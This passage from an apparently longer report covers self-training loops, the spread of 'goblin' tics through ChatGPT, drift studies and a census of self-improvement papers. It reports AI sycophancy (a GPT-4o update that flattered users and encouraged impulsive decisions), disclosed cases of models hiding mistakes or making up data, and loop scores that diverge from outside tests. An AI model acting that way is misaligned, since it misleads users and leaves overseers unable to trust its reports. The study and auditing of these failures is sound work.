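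Small gains are a bigger obstacle. In Long and colleagues' unfiltered coding loop, pass@1 on 500 tasks rose by 3.4 points over five rounds. If two versions differ on 10% of tasks and each round has one candidate, REUSE would require a gain of about 4.5 points even in the first round, so it would probably have rejected every round. Keep-if-better would have accepted all five, although the model was steadily losing variety. Neither rule measures variety, so a developer who cares about it needs a separate limit on how far it may fall.

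The finding that false acceptances do little harm may not carry over from prompts to weight training. A useless sentence in a prompt usually has no effect, and deleting it restores the old behaviour exactly. But a slightly damaged model generates the training data for its successor, so the damage can grow. Nobody has yet compared these acceptance rules over many rounds of weight training, where a strict rule might help more than it did for prompts.

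Undoing a change to the weights also takes more storage. Keeping every old prompt takes almost no space, but the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision, or 640 gigabytes for 40 rounds. Resuming training exactly where it left off also requires the optimiser's internal state, which with a common setup adds about 96 gigabytes per round. The developer can't safely keep only the latest few versions, because the rule may need a much older one. In one of the runs by Yin and colleagues, the alarm came in round 10 and the rule returned the version from round 2.

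Storage still costs less than rolling back. Going back from round 10 to round 2 discards eight rounds of generation and training. The developer also has to remove the discarded models' outputs from any accumulated training set, which is practical only if every batch is tagged with its round number. The information-gain rule of Wang and colleagues, which needs no labelled tasks, could prompt an earlier check and so reduce wasted rounds. Before training resumes, the developer should score the restored model again on tasks that were not used to choose it.

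## Evidence from deployed systems and published studies

Researchers set up most of the loops described so far as small experiments. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unplanned habit that grew across several releases of a commercial model.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

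Goblin mentions had become more common by March 2026, when GPT-5.4 came out. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, some users complained of goblins in almost every conversation. A second internal analysis found that the mentions clustered in "Nerdy", a personality users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, a per-response rate about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

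OpenAI then examined the reinforcement learning behind the Nerdy personality, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style tended to favour the answers with creature words. OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt.

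OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and a further search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant. Users later found that instruction in Codex's public code.

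Users and staff, rather than a failing evaluation, noticed the goblins each time, and OpenAI started counting afterwards. If each release counts as a round, finding the cause took longer than a round, since the next model was already in training by then. OpenAI had measured the rise much sooner. It knew in November that use of "goblin" had nearly tripled, but it apparently had no rule requiring it to investigate the training after such a rise.

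### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

OpenAI explains the growth in goblin mentions as a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often, and some of its answers become fine-tuning data, which strengthens the tendency.

The measurements support the first half of this loop well. OpenAI compared rewards for answers to the same task and tracked creature mentions during training. The evidence for the second half is weaker. OpenAI found creature words in the fine-tuning data but doesn't say how many examples contained them or what share a model had written. It also doesn't report comparing a model trained on those examples with a copy trained without them.

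A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-5.5 learned the habit from the faulty reward alone, without inherited text, since its training began before OpenAI identified that reward. OpenAI's remedy changed both the reward and the data, so a later decline in goblin mentions wouldn't show which change caused it.

An experiment inspired by the case makes the loop more plausible. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) and tested them under others. Llama-3.1-8B trained with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 60% of its answers under that prompt and 51% under the others. With three other training prompts, the habit was mostly confined to the training prompt, where the rate of goblin mentions averaged 63.5 percentage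 points higher than under the others.

Earlier training could weaken this containment. When Zhao and colleagues first taught the goblin habit with no system prompt and then trained under those three prompts, the gap shrank to 4.8 points. This was partly expected, because the first stage had already taught the model to mention goblins everywhere. But goblin training also made sycophancy, an unrelated habit taught afterwards, spread further, and its gap fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. Ordinary fine-tuning data full of goblins might therefore have made habits from later personality training spread further. The comparison is only an analogy, because the small models imitated prepared examples, while OpenAI's model learned from rewards.

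Zhao and colleagues also limited the habit's spread to other prompts by penalising any change in how the model behaved without a system prompt. The penalty cut Llama's goblin rate under the other prompts from 51% to 6%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed above 60%.

### What a word count could have caught

Comparing word counts in each new model's answers with those in an earlier model's answers to the same prompts would very likely have revealed the increase in "goblin" before users noticed it. OpenAI hasn't published how common the word was before GPT-5.1, so the sample size needed depends on an assumed starting rate. If 1 answer in 1,000 contained "goblin" before GPT-5.1 and 2.75 in 1,000 did afterwards, detecting that increase 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would take about 7,600 answers from each model.

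That calculation assumes that somebody already suspects the word "goblin". A check that covers 50,000 words needs a much stricter threshold for each one to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. It would take about 38,000 answers from each model, which is a small job for a company of OpenAI's size. Detecting the 52% rise in "gremlin" would take about 290,000 answers if that word were as rare as "goblin".

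Sampling each personality separately would have required far fewer responses. If the average was one goblin mention per 1,000 responses when OpenAI found the cluster, 300 responses from the Nerdy personality would contain about eight mentions, and 300 from the other personalities would probably contain none.

A person still has to read the uses that the count flags. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" in its data were legitimate. For this reason, *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting both the share of answers that contain an expression and the share in which a reader judges it out of place. It also recommends adjusting for length, since longer answers are more likely to contain any given tic.

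Someone could have run the same count on GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data before training began. This is the only one of these checks that would have come before the next round, but it would have missed anything the model learned directly from the reward. A count also helps only if somebody acts on it. A rule to investigate any word whose use more than doubles would have flagged "goblin" in November, but not "gremlin".

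### Two comparisons from earlier updates

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The case is a useful comparison, although the fault came from human feedback and not from a model training on its own outputs. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive results.

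The user trial was a poor check on this fault because it judged the update partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating the update had added as a reward. If users sometimes prefer flattery, both the reward and the trial favour it. OpenAI also believes that several changes that had looked beneficial separately may have caused the problem together, so testing each change alone would not have been enough.

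OpenAI recovered quickly because the previous version was still available. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday that took about a day. It has since promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when other metrics look good.

An older case shows how easily a reference set can exaggerate a decline. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The March version usually worked through the problem as instructed, in an average of 638 characters. The June version averaged four characters and nearly always answered that the number was not prime.

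The first draft of the paper tested only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" while the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that nothing in the paper showed a loss of ability. They made a similar point about the programming test, which counted code as a failure if it couldn't run exactly as printed. The June version had started adding text around its code, and nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

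The revised paper includes 500 composites, and its results split as follows.

| Numbers tested | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Primes | 97.6% correct | 2.4% correct |
| Composites | 70.4% correct | 99.8% correct |

A reference set would show a severe decline if it contained only primes, but a large improvement if it contained only composites. The March version did better on composites than Narayanan and Kapoor's reply suggests, probably because the two sets differed in difficulty. They excluded numbers with a factor below 30, but roughly 95% of randomly chosen composites in this range have one.

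The reply's main point still holds. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% and left the June version's unchanged at 51%. The June score measures how the model responded to that prompt, and a different prompt might have brought the reasoning back. Random variation can't explain the change, however. Kaplan notes that the same paper measured how often a version gave a different answer when asked again, and the rates were only 2.8% and 7.0%. A developer who depends on one fixed prompt loses accuracy even if the model still has the ability. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that performance on some tasks might get worse even though most metrics had improved.

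### Later disclosures

Laboratories have published more about behavioural faults since then, though little of it concerns self-training. According to *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes or making up data in September 2026 and set out how it would report such incidents in future.

Wu and colleagues describe other disclosures from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic now scores its models for sycophancy from 1 to 10, where lower is better, using about 4,000 automated investigations per model. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. OpenAI's release process had no test of this kind in April 2025.

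Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and three days later replaced it, under the same name, with a version less prone to repeating itself. Outsiders who want to measure drift therefore have to record dates as well as model names. Kaplan cites a similar problem with ChatGPT-5, which another group tested twice under one name, two months apart. Between the two tests, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

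Even with these disclosures, Wu and colleagues found few measurements for comparing verbal tics between the newest models. For example, OpenAI's September 2026 note on improving its models' writing gives selected before-and-after examples but no rates.

### A census of published studies

Academic researchers can publish their loops in full, but many omit the checks that would reveal drift. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for papers up to 17 October 2026 that mention recursive self-improvement. In 114 of the 173 papers they found, the researchers had run and evaluated the loop they presented, and 90 of those papers describe their own system as recursively self-improving. Some of the loops change prompts, tools or memory but not the model's weights, so the census covers more than self-training.

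An AI assistant read every paper and proposed the codes. A human then coded a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the assistant's answers, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the human in 174. One of the 30 papers turned out to be ineligible. Chen and colleagues clarified their rules and had the assistant recode the affected items. Outside the sample, no human checked the codes, except for comparisons of improvement procedures.

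The table compares the full results with the human-coded sample. Kappa measures how much the assistant and the human agreed beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

| Feature of the evaluation | 90 self-described systems | Human-coded sample of 29 (95% interval) | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Test tasks unused for any selection | 60% | 41% (26–59) | 0.36 |
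| Outside tests at successive rounds or checkpoints | 43% | 45% (28–62) | 0.57 |
| Two or more reruns of the whole loop, each tested | 22% | 14% (5–31) | 0.87 |
| Null or no-feedback control | 19% | 28% (15–46) | 0.33 |
| Acceptance rule that allows for noise | 19% | 14% (5–31) | 0.14 |

The figure for reruns is the most trustworthy, because the two coders nearly always agreed on it. The 60% is probably too high, because the sample includes 22 of the 90 self-described systems, and only 45% of those 22 used test tasks that had played no part in selection. The assistant seems to have overcounted papers that did this. It may have undercounted null controls, which were more common in the human-coded sample.

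For the null controls in the census, the researcher runs the whole loop with its feedback removed or shuffled, instead of using a frozen copy of the model. This shows how much apparent progress comes from selection alone. Chen and colleagues calculate what would happen if 99 proposals were all exactly as good as the starting system and their scores differed only by independent noise. The first proposal has a 1 in 2 chance of setting a new record, the second 1 in 3, and so on down to 1 in 100, which adds up to about 4.2 expected accepted changes. If the noise is normally distributed, the log would also show an average gain of 2.5 standard deviations because of the winner's curse.

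The census records only what papers report, so some researchers may have run checks they didn't mention. It also misses work that doesn't use the search phrase. To check whether this matters, Chen and colleagues coded 20 well-known self-improvement papers, including *STaR*, most of them from outside the search. The results were similar. Of the 20 papers, 45% tested on tasks that weren't used for selection, 25% tested two or more reruns, and 20% had a null control.

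Comparing the loop's own score with an outside score for the same rounds is the most direct way to see the two diverge, but only 10 of the 90 studies report both. One of these studies covers ECG-RSI, a system that reads heart recordings. Over three rounds, ECG-RSI cut its error on the tasks that guided the loop from 39.6% to 21.3%. Its gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.1 points to 3.0 and then 0.4, and its scores on three of them worsened in the last round.

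Including looser comparisons, 26 of the 90 studies report enough to show whether gains inside the loop carried over to outside tests. In 22 of them, at least some of the gains shrank, reversed or failed to carry over. The 22 of 26 is not a failure rate, because researchers may be more likely to report both scores when the difference is interesting, and some of the cases concern a baseline or a discarded variant.
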